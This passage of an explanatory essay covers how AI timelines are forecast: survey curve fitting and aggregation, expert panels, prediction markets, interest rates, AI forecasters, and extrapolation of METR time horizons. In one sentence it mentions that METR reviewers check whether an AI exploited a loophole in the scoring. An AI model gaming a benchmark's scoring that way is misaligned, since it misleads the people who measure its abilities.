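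AI Impacts accepts that individual respondents must be fairly inaccurate on average, but argues that their combined forecast could still be reasonable. This is possible if the errors cancel out, though a wide spread of answers is not evidence that they do.

Some critics also doubt that respondents can estimate small probabilities well. In an experiment that Karger and colleagues reported in 2023, people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than the usual ones. AI Impacts replies that somebody who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, and would have no reason to choose 5%. It also knows of no other experiment with the same result. The problem is less serious for timelines,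 because most of the useful answers lie between 10% and 90%.

The 2023 survey included a partial check on the forecast dates. It asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If a quarter of the distance had taken five years, the rest would take another fifteen at the same speed, assuming no progress had been made before the researcher started. The median projection from these answers was 19 years, compared with direct forecasts of 24 years for HLMI and 93 years for FAOL. All three figures come from the same people, so the agreement between the 19-year and 24-year figures doesn't prove that either is right, but it does make the FAOL figure look like an outlier. Most respondents also reported that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, which isn't reflected in the 19-year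 projection.

AI Impacts finally replies that guessing is unavoidable. A government that decides whether to regulate AI is already guessing how fast AI will improve, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are usually better than one official's unstated assumption. AI Impacts also warns people to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

These surveys are much more useful for learning what AI researchers believe than for predicting whether HLMI will arrive in 2040 or 2060. Of the respondents who received fixed dates, at least 85% gave HLMI a one in ten chance or better within 40 years. It is therefore wrong to claim that hardly any AI researchers take the idea seriously, even if the respondents are poor forecasters.

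### Turning three answers into a curve

Each respondent supplied three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. To combine thousands of these answers, the organisers need to know what each person would have said about the years in between. They also need to merge answers from people who were given fixed dates with answers from people who were given fixed probabilities. The fixed dates differed between questions, with the latest 40 years ahead for HLMI and 50 years ahead for FAOL.

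Researchers usually fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, showing the probability rising over time. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves that start at zero and have a long tail to the right. Two numbers determine the shape of a gamma curve, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through a third. For each respondent, they chose the curve that minimised the sum of the squared differences between the respondent's three probabilities and the curve's.

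Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, found that the fitted curves sometimes badly misrepresented respondents' answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which removed nearly all of the respondent's doubt. That changes the odds from 9:1 to about 5,000:1. Measured by squared error, the miss is small, because the two probabilities differ by only about ten percentage points. It counts as no worse than changing 50% to 60%, which moves the odds only from 1:1 to 3:2.

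Adamczewski recommends a different penalty, called log loss. If *p* is the respondent's probability and *q* is the curve's, the penalty for each point is

−[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)].

Log loss is smallest when *q* equals *p*, and grows very quickly as *q* approaches 0% or 100% while *p* does not. Compared with a perfect match, the error in this example adds about 26 times as much log loss as turning 50% into 60%. A computer that minimises log loss will therefore avoid that error.

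A more thorough fix is to use curves flexible enough to pass through all three points. Adamczewski had developed such curves earlier and sells access to them, but has published the ones for this survey so that others can check the results.

Refitting the curves hardly changed the combined forecast. More than 15% of the original curves fitted extremely badly, but most were acceptable, and the errors made little difference when Adamczewski averaged thousands of curves. Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why the effect was so small. Anyone running a similar survey would do well to choose a curve that matches each person's answers, then spend the remaining time on how to combine them.

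### Combining the curves

Each respondent's curve plots probability against year. Researchers can combine the curves by picking a year, such as 2050, and combining the respondents' probabilities for it, or by picking a probability, such as 50%, and combining the years in which each curve reaches it.

Averaging the years doesn't give a useful forecast, because a few people entered enormous numbers. For a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), the mean answer was about 784,000 years and the median was 70 years.

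Averaging the probabilities is more sensible, since nobody can go above 100%. This was the method in all the published ESPAI results. Its weakness is that it barely notices the difference between an unlikely event and an extremely unlikely one. Adamczewski illustrates this with two pairs of forecasts, and compares the ordinary average with a popular alternative, the geometric mean of odds:

| Forecasts | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
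|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

The calculation for the right-hand column starts by turning each probability into odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 1% becomes 1/99, and 10% becomes 1/9. The square root of their product is about 0.0335. Dividing this by one plus itself, 1.0335, turns it back into a probability, 3.2%. With n people, the calculation uses the nth root of the product of all n odds.

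When the lower of two forecasts drops from 1% to 0.1%, their ordinary average falls by less than half a percentage point, while the geometric mean of their odds falls by about two-thirds. The larger drop is better if the forecaster has good reasons for saying 0.1% instead of 1%, because the ordinary average barely reflects that information. But if the forecaster just means "probably not", the geometric mean of odds gives that answer too much influence over the combined forecast.

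Many ESPAI respondents answered 0% or 100%. The method multiplies respondents' odds together, so a single answer of 0%, which means odds of zero, could bring the whole group's forecast to 0% whatever the thousands of others thought. An analyst can prevent this by setting a floor and a ceiling for the answers, but the result then depends heavily on the floor chosen. If two forecasts are 0% and 10%, the combined forecast is 3.2% with a floor of 1% and 1.0% with a floor of 0.1%. Adamczewski rejected the method for the main forecast for this reason.

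The same experiment did show how much information the ordinary average loses about extreme answers. For both HLMI and FAOL, it gave roughly the same results as the geometric mean of odds with a floor of about 10% and a ceiling of about 90%, so it treats an answer of 1% much like an answer of 10%. That is hard to justify in a survey in which half of the respondents name the years when their probability would reach 10% and 90%.

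The remaining option is to take the median probability for each year. It is safe from wild answers, and it also settles which direction to work in. If half of the respondents reach 50% by 2060, then the median probability for 2060 is 50% and the median year for 50% is 2060. But the median ignores how far away the other answers are, and on this subject they are often very far away. These are the answers from people who received fixed dates, before any curve fitting:

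| Milestone | Average probability | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 18.3% | 10% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 34.7% | 30% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 54.6% | 50% |
| FAOL within 10 years | 6.0% | 0% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 12.3% | 2% |
| FAOL within 50 years | 24.7% | 10% |

The average is higher in every row because a minority of respondents give a high probability to automation coming soon. The pattern reverses for later years, when most respondents consider FAOL nearly certain by 2500 and a doubtful minority pulls the average down. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents answers near 0% and another near 100%, with relatively few in between. No single number summarizes such answers well. Hardly anyone would hold the view expressed by an average of 50%, and the median could move from one group to the other if a few people changed their minds.

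Adamczewski chose the median, mostly for convenience, and had "very low" confidence that this was an improvement. The choice has a large effect on the results. The average is arguably better for someone preparing for HLMI to arrive early, because the median can obscure the minority who expect that. They may be wrong, but an 18% chance of HLMI within ten years calls for more preparation than a 10% chance. A survey organiser who can't decide between the two should publish both.

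### One date or a range

Adamczewski made one further change that matters more than any of the statistics. The reanalysis treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools the answers with equal weight. The table compares the result with the original method. (The original method gives 2110 for FAOL in Adamczewski's recalculation and 2116 in the published paper.)

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
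|---|---|---|---|
| Original, HLMI only | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original, FAOL only | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both milestones, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The argument for pooling is that journalists and other researchers will repeat only one number, whatever the organisers publish, and if there are two they will pick the one that suits them. The argument against is that nobody was asked about the pooled milestone. If researchers really do mean different things by "tasks" and "occupations", then 2073 is not a forecast for any specific event. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in the decision to pool.

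The pooled forecast also looks more certain than the original ones. Its probability rises from 20% to 80% over 55 years, compared with 79 years for HLMI and almost 800 for FAOL. Both analyses used the same answers, so researchers didn't become more certain between them. The median always produces a narrower forecast than the average here because it leaves out the people at both ends.

There is good reason to distrust a median year quoted on its own, because an analyst can get 2047, 2073 or 2110 from the same set of answers by making different defensible choices. Readers also can't tell from the median how likely an early arrival is, so Adamczewski advises quoting the 20% and 80% points instead.

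Those two points describe only the middle of the group, so a fuller summary should also show how much respondents disagreed. The combined forecast for automation by 2048 is 20%, but the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. For 2103, the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%.

Earlier graphs of the results had a shaded band around the combined curve that was easy to mistake for this range. The band was a 95% confidence interval, which shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion. It narrows as more people reply, even if they disagree just as much, which is why it was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. A band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would have covered almost the whole graph.

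For a one-sentence summary, Adamczewski suggests saying that experts think full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. This omits the one in five chance that it happens before 2048, which matters to readers planning for the next twenty years.

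## Running expert panels, tournaments and prediction markets

Everyone who completed the 2023 ESPAI could collect $50, however carefully they answered. Most respondents were also new in each survey, so when the median answer changed, the organisers had to work out whether researchers had changed their minds or different researchers had replied.

Panel organizers question the same people repeatedly, ask for their reasons and can pay them more for accurate answers. Tournaments and prediction markets reward anyone who forecasts well, whether or not they are experts in AI.

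### Recruiting the panel

Murphy and colleagues wanted LEAP to include the experts a policymaker would be most likely to consult. They listed candidates using citation counts, highly rated conference papers, work on leading AI models and jobs at influential institutions. They also invited 172 people other invitees had recommended. In total, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public completed at least one of the first three surveys.

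Of the 4,013 people on the expanded lists, 280 took part. That response rate of about 7% was less than half of ESPAI's, though LEAP required a much larger commitment. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, made up 14% of the original lists and 28% of respondents. The organisers counted anyone working on AI safety as having such ties. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of the lists and 8% of respondents.

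The organisers corrected for this by weighting the answers, so that one from a researcher at a leading company counts for roughly twice as much as it otherwise would. This method, called raking, adjusts the weights until the panel matches the lists on age, experience, education and several other characteristics at once. Weighting hardly changed the main results, which is reassuring, but it can't correct the results if the company researchers who joined think differently from the colleagues who were too busy.

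Keeping panellists is also difficult. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by another 4% before the third. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys. Superforecasters receive $1,000 but spend longer on each survey, a median of 90 minutes compared with 44 for experts.

### Questions, reasons and rewards

LEAP's surveys, known as waves, come out about once a month and have five or six forecasting questions each. Some questions ask for the probability of an event. Others ask about a quantity, such as the best FrontierMath score in 2030, and panellists give three values, which they think it has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. A few ask for a single number. The subjects have ranged from robotics to geopolitics. Wave 10 covered the possible benefits of AI and was reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts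 Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

Panellists also write down their reasons, which came to 1.7 million words in the first three waves. The organisers use these reasons to find out why forecasts differ, and sometimes to write new questions. For example, in Wave 1, panellists described the main cognitive limitations of AI in their own words. In Wave 2, they forecast what percentage of the panel would still consider each of those limitations serious at the end of 2030.

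The organisers award prizes for good reasoning and for accuracy. They score probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and panellists get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a panellist who thinks an event is 70% likely, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% would raise that to 0.30.

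A similar rule covers the three-value questions. For the 25th percentile, it penalizes an answer that is too high three times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. The best strategy is to name a value that the truth has a one in four chance of falling below.

Because panellists give ranges, the organisers can separate each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts. They combine all the forecasts into one distribution and split its variance into the average variance of the individual forecasts and the variance of their averages. In the first three waves, these made up 49% and 51% of the total, so about half of the variance would remain even if all the experts' forecasts had the same average.

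### What the panel forecast in spring 2026

Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, was the first to repeat a question from an earlier wave. It used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panellists gave the probability that AI would reach each level by 2040.

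The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who had completed both waves. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. A change in membership can't explain these increases. Individual answers changed much more than the averages, with 15% of participants going up by more than one level and 11% going down by more than one.

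The median expert forecast that the record on METR's 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The median superforecaster forecast 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public 3 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Less than three weeks later, before the survey closed, METR added the preview of Mythos, which raised the record to 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was most of the increase that the median expert and superforecaster had expected by the end of the year, and slightly more than the median member of the public had expected.

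Forecasters estimated the chance of AGI before 2100 and, assuming it comes by then, the year it would arrive. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, and the median superforecaster answered 80% and 2047.

The experts' two answers imply only about a 40% overall chance by 2050. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065. If the probability is spread evenly over those fifteen years, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

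Multiplying the answers is exact for one person, but not for a group. Suppose a panel has three members. Their answers to the first part are 30%, 80% and 95%, and their chances of AGI by 2050, assuming it comes before 2100, are 20%, 50% and 90%. Multiplying the two medians gives 40%. The members' own overall chances depend on who gave which answers:

| Chance before 2100 | If the matching chances by 2050 are | Overall chance by 2050 | If the matching chances by 2050 are instead | Overall chance by 2050 |
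|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 27% | 20% | 6% |
| 80% | 20% | 16% | 90% | 72% |
| 95% | 50% | 47.5% | 50% | 47.5% |
| **Median** | | **27%** | | **47.5%** |

The member who doubts that AGI will ever come thinks that, if it does, it will come soon in the first version and late in the second. The published medians are the same in both versions. Anyone who runs a panel with a two-part question should avoid this problem by multiplying each panellist's two answers before taking the median.

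In the first three waves, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts. By Wave 8, their Richter scale forecasts nearly matched those of experts, and they gave earlier dates for AGI and for eight-hour software tasks. The public still expected slower progress, with a median of 2037 for the eight-hour tasks, compared with 2030 for experts.

### The Metaculus forecast

The median on Metaculus's long-running question about general AI has moved a long way in both directions:

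| Forecast made | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | About 2070 |
| Early 2025 | 2027 | About 2031 |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 |
| June 2026 | March 2029 | February 2033 |
| Late 2026 | | April 2030 |

The first three rows come from 80,000 Hours. The June figures come from Metaculus, where about 1,900 people had made forecasts by then. The median forecast moved two years later, then almost three years earlier in less than six months. AI made breakthroughs in mathematics during the same period, and Todd found that almost nobody had forecast them, but the timing alone doesn't prove that they caused the change.

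The definition makes the date hard to use. 80,000 Hours considers it too strict because it includes robotics, and too loose because it doesn't require AI to carry out long projects or have original scientific insights. A system could meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

The crowd forecast on a second Metaculus question, about when "weakly general" AI will arrive, proved too early. The Decoder reported that the forecast had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. January 2026 passed without the question being resolved, and by June 2026 the median was June 2028. Among other things, a single system has to answer the mathematics questions in a college entrance exam and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Developers may have little reason to test for that combination, so the date could move later even while AI improves quickly.

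### Turning prices into probabilities

On a prediction market, people trade contracts such as one that pays $1 if AI passes a certain test by December and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 30 cents, people usually read that as a 30% chance. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% values the contract at 40 cents and expects to make 10 cents by buying it. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, until the money on the two sides balances. Traders with more money or more confidence therefore have more influence, whereas each LEAP panellist's influence depends only on the organisers' weights.

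This works much less well for distant events. If a contract on AGI by the end of 2050 costs 70 cents, a trader who thinks the true chance is 50% could buy the opposite contract for 30 cents and expect it to pay out 50 cents on average. But 30 cents saved at 4% interest for 24 years grows to about 77 cents, so the trader is better off leaving the money in the bank, and the price stays at 70 cents.

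An exchange could fix that problem by paying interest on people's stakes, but it could do little about the possibility that winners would have no use for the money because AGI had made everyone rich or killed everyone.

Prizes in tournaments and panels have the same problem. A prize for the best forecast of 2065 gives forecasters little reason to work hard in 2026. Even on questions that resolve soon, prizes can reward exaggeration. If only the top few of 300 forecasters win anything, someone who thinks an event is 80% likely may improve their chance of winning by saying 95%. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top performers could encourage this.

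LEAP's main approach to judging long-range forecasts is to ask many questions that resolve within a few years, see which panellists do well, and then look at what they forecast for later decades. The organisers have also considered rewarding panellists for predicting one another's answers, because those predictions could be scored immediately. That would give panellists a reason to think carefully now, but anyone who had noticed something that everyone else had missed would earn more by ignoring it. Respondents also easily lose track of whether they are forecasting events or opinions, as the dispute over the wording of LEAP's scenarios showed.

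### Reading timelines from interest rates

Financial markets already set prices for the distant future, with far more money at stake than any prediction market. In *AGI and the EMH*, Halperin, Mazlish and Chow (2023) used real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation, to argue against short timelines. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save. Less saving and more borrowing both push real rates up. Yet real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low in January 2023, so either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or it would come much sooner than investors expected.

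A standard formula in economics shows the size of the effect:

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance that everyone dies, *g* is the growth of income per person, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With *ρ* at 1%, *δ* at zero, *γ* at 1 and growth at 2%, the interest rate is 3%. Expected growth of 10% would raise the rate to 11%, and a 10% yearly chance of extinction, with growth still at 2%, would raise it to 13%. If most investors expected either, the rise in interest rates would be easy to see.

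The argument relies on someone noticing when interest rates are too low and profiting by correcting them. Traders can bet on higher rates, but they profit only if other investors come to agree before AI arrives. After that, the winnings may be worthless or unnecessary. Someone who expects the end of the world could spend more, but one person's spending is too small to move global interest rates. A commenter on the appendix, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, added that no analyst is paid to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% to help a client decide how much to spend.

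According to the appendix, share prices are not a better guide. The company that builds AGI might not be publicly traded, and higher interest rates reduce the present value of every company's future profits, so expectations of AGI could raise or lower share prices.

Low interest rates in 2023 were reasonable evidence that most investors weren't planning for AGI soon. They were much weaker evidence that AGI was far away, because investors had no special knowledge of AI and little to gain from acquiring it. A rise in rates would also be ambiguous, because governments borrowing more, or companies borrowing to build data centres, could cause one even if nobody changed their mind about AGI.

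### AI systems as forecasters

A panel takes weeks to answer a handful of questions, while an AI system can answer one in minutes. A fair test of the AI's accuracy uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, because the AI may have come across the answers to older questions in its training data or in a web search. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of tests by Metaculus, warns that most claims of AI matching the best humans were based on questions that had already resolved.

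ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares forecasts by AI models with those of superforecasters. Its questions come from data series such as share prices and from prediction platforms. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of every AI model. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them.

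The superforecasters' overall score was still slightly better than Cassi's, with a *p*-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would put the superforecasters at least that far ahead about 41% of the time. The test therefore found no clear difference between them, though this doesn't prove they are equally accurate. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on the questions from prediction platforms, a first for any AI system.

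Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but some of its criticisms are strong. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how those forecasters would have done on the newer questions. They worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters normally do better in teams. ForecastBench also shows AI systems current prediction-market prices, so a system can score well without skill by copying them. An earlier model's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. The institute acknowledged that its human data were getting old, and it planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

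Metaculus avoids the old-data problem by having humans and AI systems answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters, or bots. The scores below show the bot team's average points per question against the professionals, so zero is a tie:

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
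| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In summer 2026 the professionals led the bot team by 0.26 points (*p* = 0.935). If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear in about 94% of such tournaments. The best individual humans still did better than the best individual bots, taking the top four places. Adding more bots made the bot team worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08, so the choice of members matters when combining AI forecasts.

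On 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thought AI was close to competing with the best humans, after arguing a year earlier that it couldn't. Although de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, he described these results as more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons.

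Together, the tests show that the best AI systems are about as good as top human forecasters on short-range questions. The exact ranking matters less to most users than the cost, because they can now cheaply ask an AI system a question that a team of superforecasters would take weeks to study.

### Can they forecast AI?

People planning for AGI want to know about events decades away and the effects of decisions nobody has made yet. The tests above provide little evidence about either, because their questions mostly resolve within months and concern things like elections and share prices.

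To answer a conditional question, forecasters estimate how likely one event is if another happens. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, in a test about a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters, and the institute was preparing a new test.

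Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. Suppose a government wants to know whether licensing AI companies would delay AGI. AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and the government is more likely to introduce licences if it is fast:

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government introduces licences | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of AGI by 2035 with licences | 50% | 10% |
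| Chance of AGI by 2035 without licences | 60% | 20% |

Licences lower the chance of AGI by ten percentage points, from 60% to 50% if progress is fast and from 20% to 10% if it is slow. But if the forecaster knows only that the government has introduced licences, there is an 80% chance that progress is fast, so the chance of AGI is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Without licences, there is a 20% chance that progress is fast, so the chance of AGI is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20%, or 28%. Somebody who compared 42% with 28% would wrongly conclude that licences make AGI more likely.

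The remedy is to make separate forecasts for fast and slow progress, and for anything else that affects both the decision and the outcome. Ten such factors, each with two possible values, would produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but not for an AI system. Alexander reports that at least one company already does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

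People who forecast other subjects well have done badly at forecasting AI progress. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI published its solution to one in September. A single miss could be bad luck, but Todd found that over 18 months superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI more than any other group. General forecasting skill doesn't seem to help much here, and knowing about AI doesn't always help either. On 38 short-range questions from an earlier tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall.

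AI forecasters also have a handicap on long-range questions. De Neufville thinks their great advantage is that they can ground almost every part of a forecast in past frequencies and detailed analysis, but AGI has no past frequencies. A system that searches the web will find Metaculus, LEAP and ESPAI, so its date for AGI could easily be a blend of theirs. Counting it as an extra forecast would then count the same opinions twice.

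Anyone who wants to use an AI forecaster can start by giving it the same near-term questions about AI as a human panel, without showing it the panel's answers. Most of these questions will resolve within a year or two. If the system repeatedly underestimates the next year's models, there is no special reason to trust its forecasts for 2050.

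## Extrapolating a measured trend

Panellists and traders can arrive at a number in any way they like. A forecaster who extrapolates follows steps that other people can repeat:

1. Choose a measure of AI performance that covers several years of systems.
2. Fit a growth curve to the results.
3. Choose the level of the measure that stands for the milestone.
4. Extend the curve to that level and read off the date.

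Anyone who disagrees with the result can change one step and see how far the date moves. It often moves by years.

### How METR measures time horizon

METR's time horizon is the measure that AI forecasters extrapolate most often. Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because it is hard to tell from a benchmark score alone what an AI can do in practice. They found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3.

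METR first measures how long tasks take people, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It pays professionals with an average of five years' experience to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. An AI then gets six attempts at each task, and reviewers check suspicious successes in case it exploited a loophole in the scoring.

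AI systems succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which relates the probability of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* (log *h* − log *t*)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how quickly those odds fall as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *β* is 1, the odds are 1:1 on a four-hour task, 2:1 on a two-hour task and 4:1 on a one-hour task. Odds of 4:1 mean an 80% chance of success, so this AI's 80% time horizon is one hour.

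A time horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the AI spends on it, and AI systems usually finish several times faster than people. METR also warns that a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours, while someone who already knows the project might need much less time. Success at the 50% horizon also varies from task to task. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

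### How the Epoch Capabilities Index merges benchmarks

Most benchmarks are informative for only a few years, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many of them into one scale that covers a wider range of capability. Epoch AI gives each model a capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly the expected score rises for stronger models.

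The models don't all have to take the same tests. If models A and B took an old benchmark, and B and C took a newer one, B's results on both make it possible to compare A with C. This makes the index useful for estimating the time horizons of models that METR hasn't tested.

But the index has no natural unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a scale on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement. Lewis compares ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same size as the step from 115 to 130. A straight line on an ECI graph therefore depends partly on the statistical model that produced the index. Time horizon has a real unit, the hour, but going from 1,000 hours to 2,000 may not be as easy as going from one to two.

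### From a doubling time to a date

If a measure doubles at a steady rate, the forecaster only has to count the doublings between today's value and the target:

months = doubling time in months × log₂(target ÷ current value)

The 80% time horizon was 3.1 hours in spring 2026. Suppose a forecaster uses an 80% horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, as a proxy for the milestone. That is 645 times as long, or 9.3 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches the target in 37 months, in spring 2029. If it doubles every five and a half months, it takes 51 months, until summer 2030. A target of three working years is 10.9 doublings away, which takes 60 months at the slower rate, until spring 2031.

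The right doubling time is a matter of dispute, because it depends on which years the forecaster fits. It also depends on the tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced the original set of 170 tasks with a set of 228, most of them the same. These are the doubling times for the 50% horizon, and METR says the trend for the 80% horizon is very similar:

| Period fitted | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
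|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row is a weak test of the revision, because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. For later years, the new tasks made growth look faster. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulties.

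The next table shows how many months AI would need to reach three possible targets, starting from 3.1 hours:

| Target for the 80% horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 5.5 months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 17 | 23 | 32 | 37 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 27 | 37 | 51 | 60 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 32 | 44 | 60 | 70 |

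The dates in the table run from September 2027 to early 2032, although they all start from the same measurement. An error in that measurement would change them much less than the choice of target and fitted period does. If the true horizon were half or twice as long as METR estimated, each date would move by one doubling time, which is only four months in the second column. Anyone who publishes a date from this method should therefore also state the target and the fitted period.

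Forecasters do change these choices. The AI Futures Project uses time horizon as one input to its AI Futures Model. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to four and the 80% horizon needed for an "automated coder" from three years to one. (A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.) In the table, those two changes bring the date forward by 23 months, from 60 to 37. About 16 of those months come from the doubling time, which he changed partly because of new measurements. The rest come from the target, which he lowered because he found Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

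Lifland and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They also reported strong disagreement about whether growth will be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than its predecessor, AI would reach a time horizon of one working year in about 25 months, instead of 37 with constant four-month doublings. The infinite series of doublings adds up to 40 months (4 ÷ 0.1), so AI would reach any finite time horizon, however long, within that time.

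METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It had seen no slowdown, so it rejected an S-shaped curve, which levels off. Without a slowdown, tiny changes in the data would put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. A good fit to the past is weak evidence about growth over another nine or ten doublings, since curves that look alike so far can diverge later.

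### Running out of long tasks

The newest models matter most for a forecast and are the hardest to measure. METR's revised set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the rest.

The first symptom is a very wide confidence interval. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twelve times the lower end, or about 3.6 doublings, which would take almost 15 months at four months per doubling.

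In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20, but Cotra went higher in case the faster recent trend continued. Cotra put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40. Several weeks later, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours. Cotra doesn't take that figure literally, but concluded that the forecast was much too conservative.

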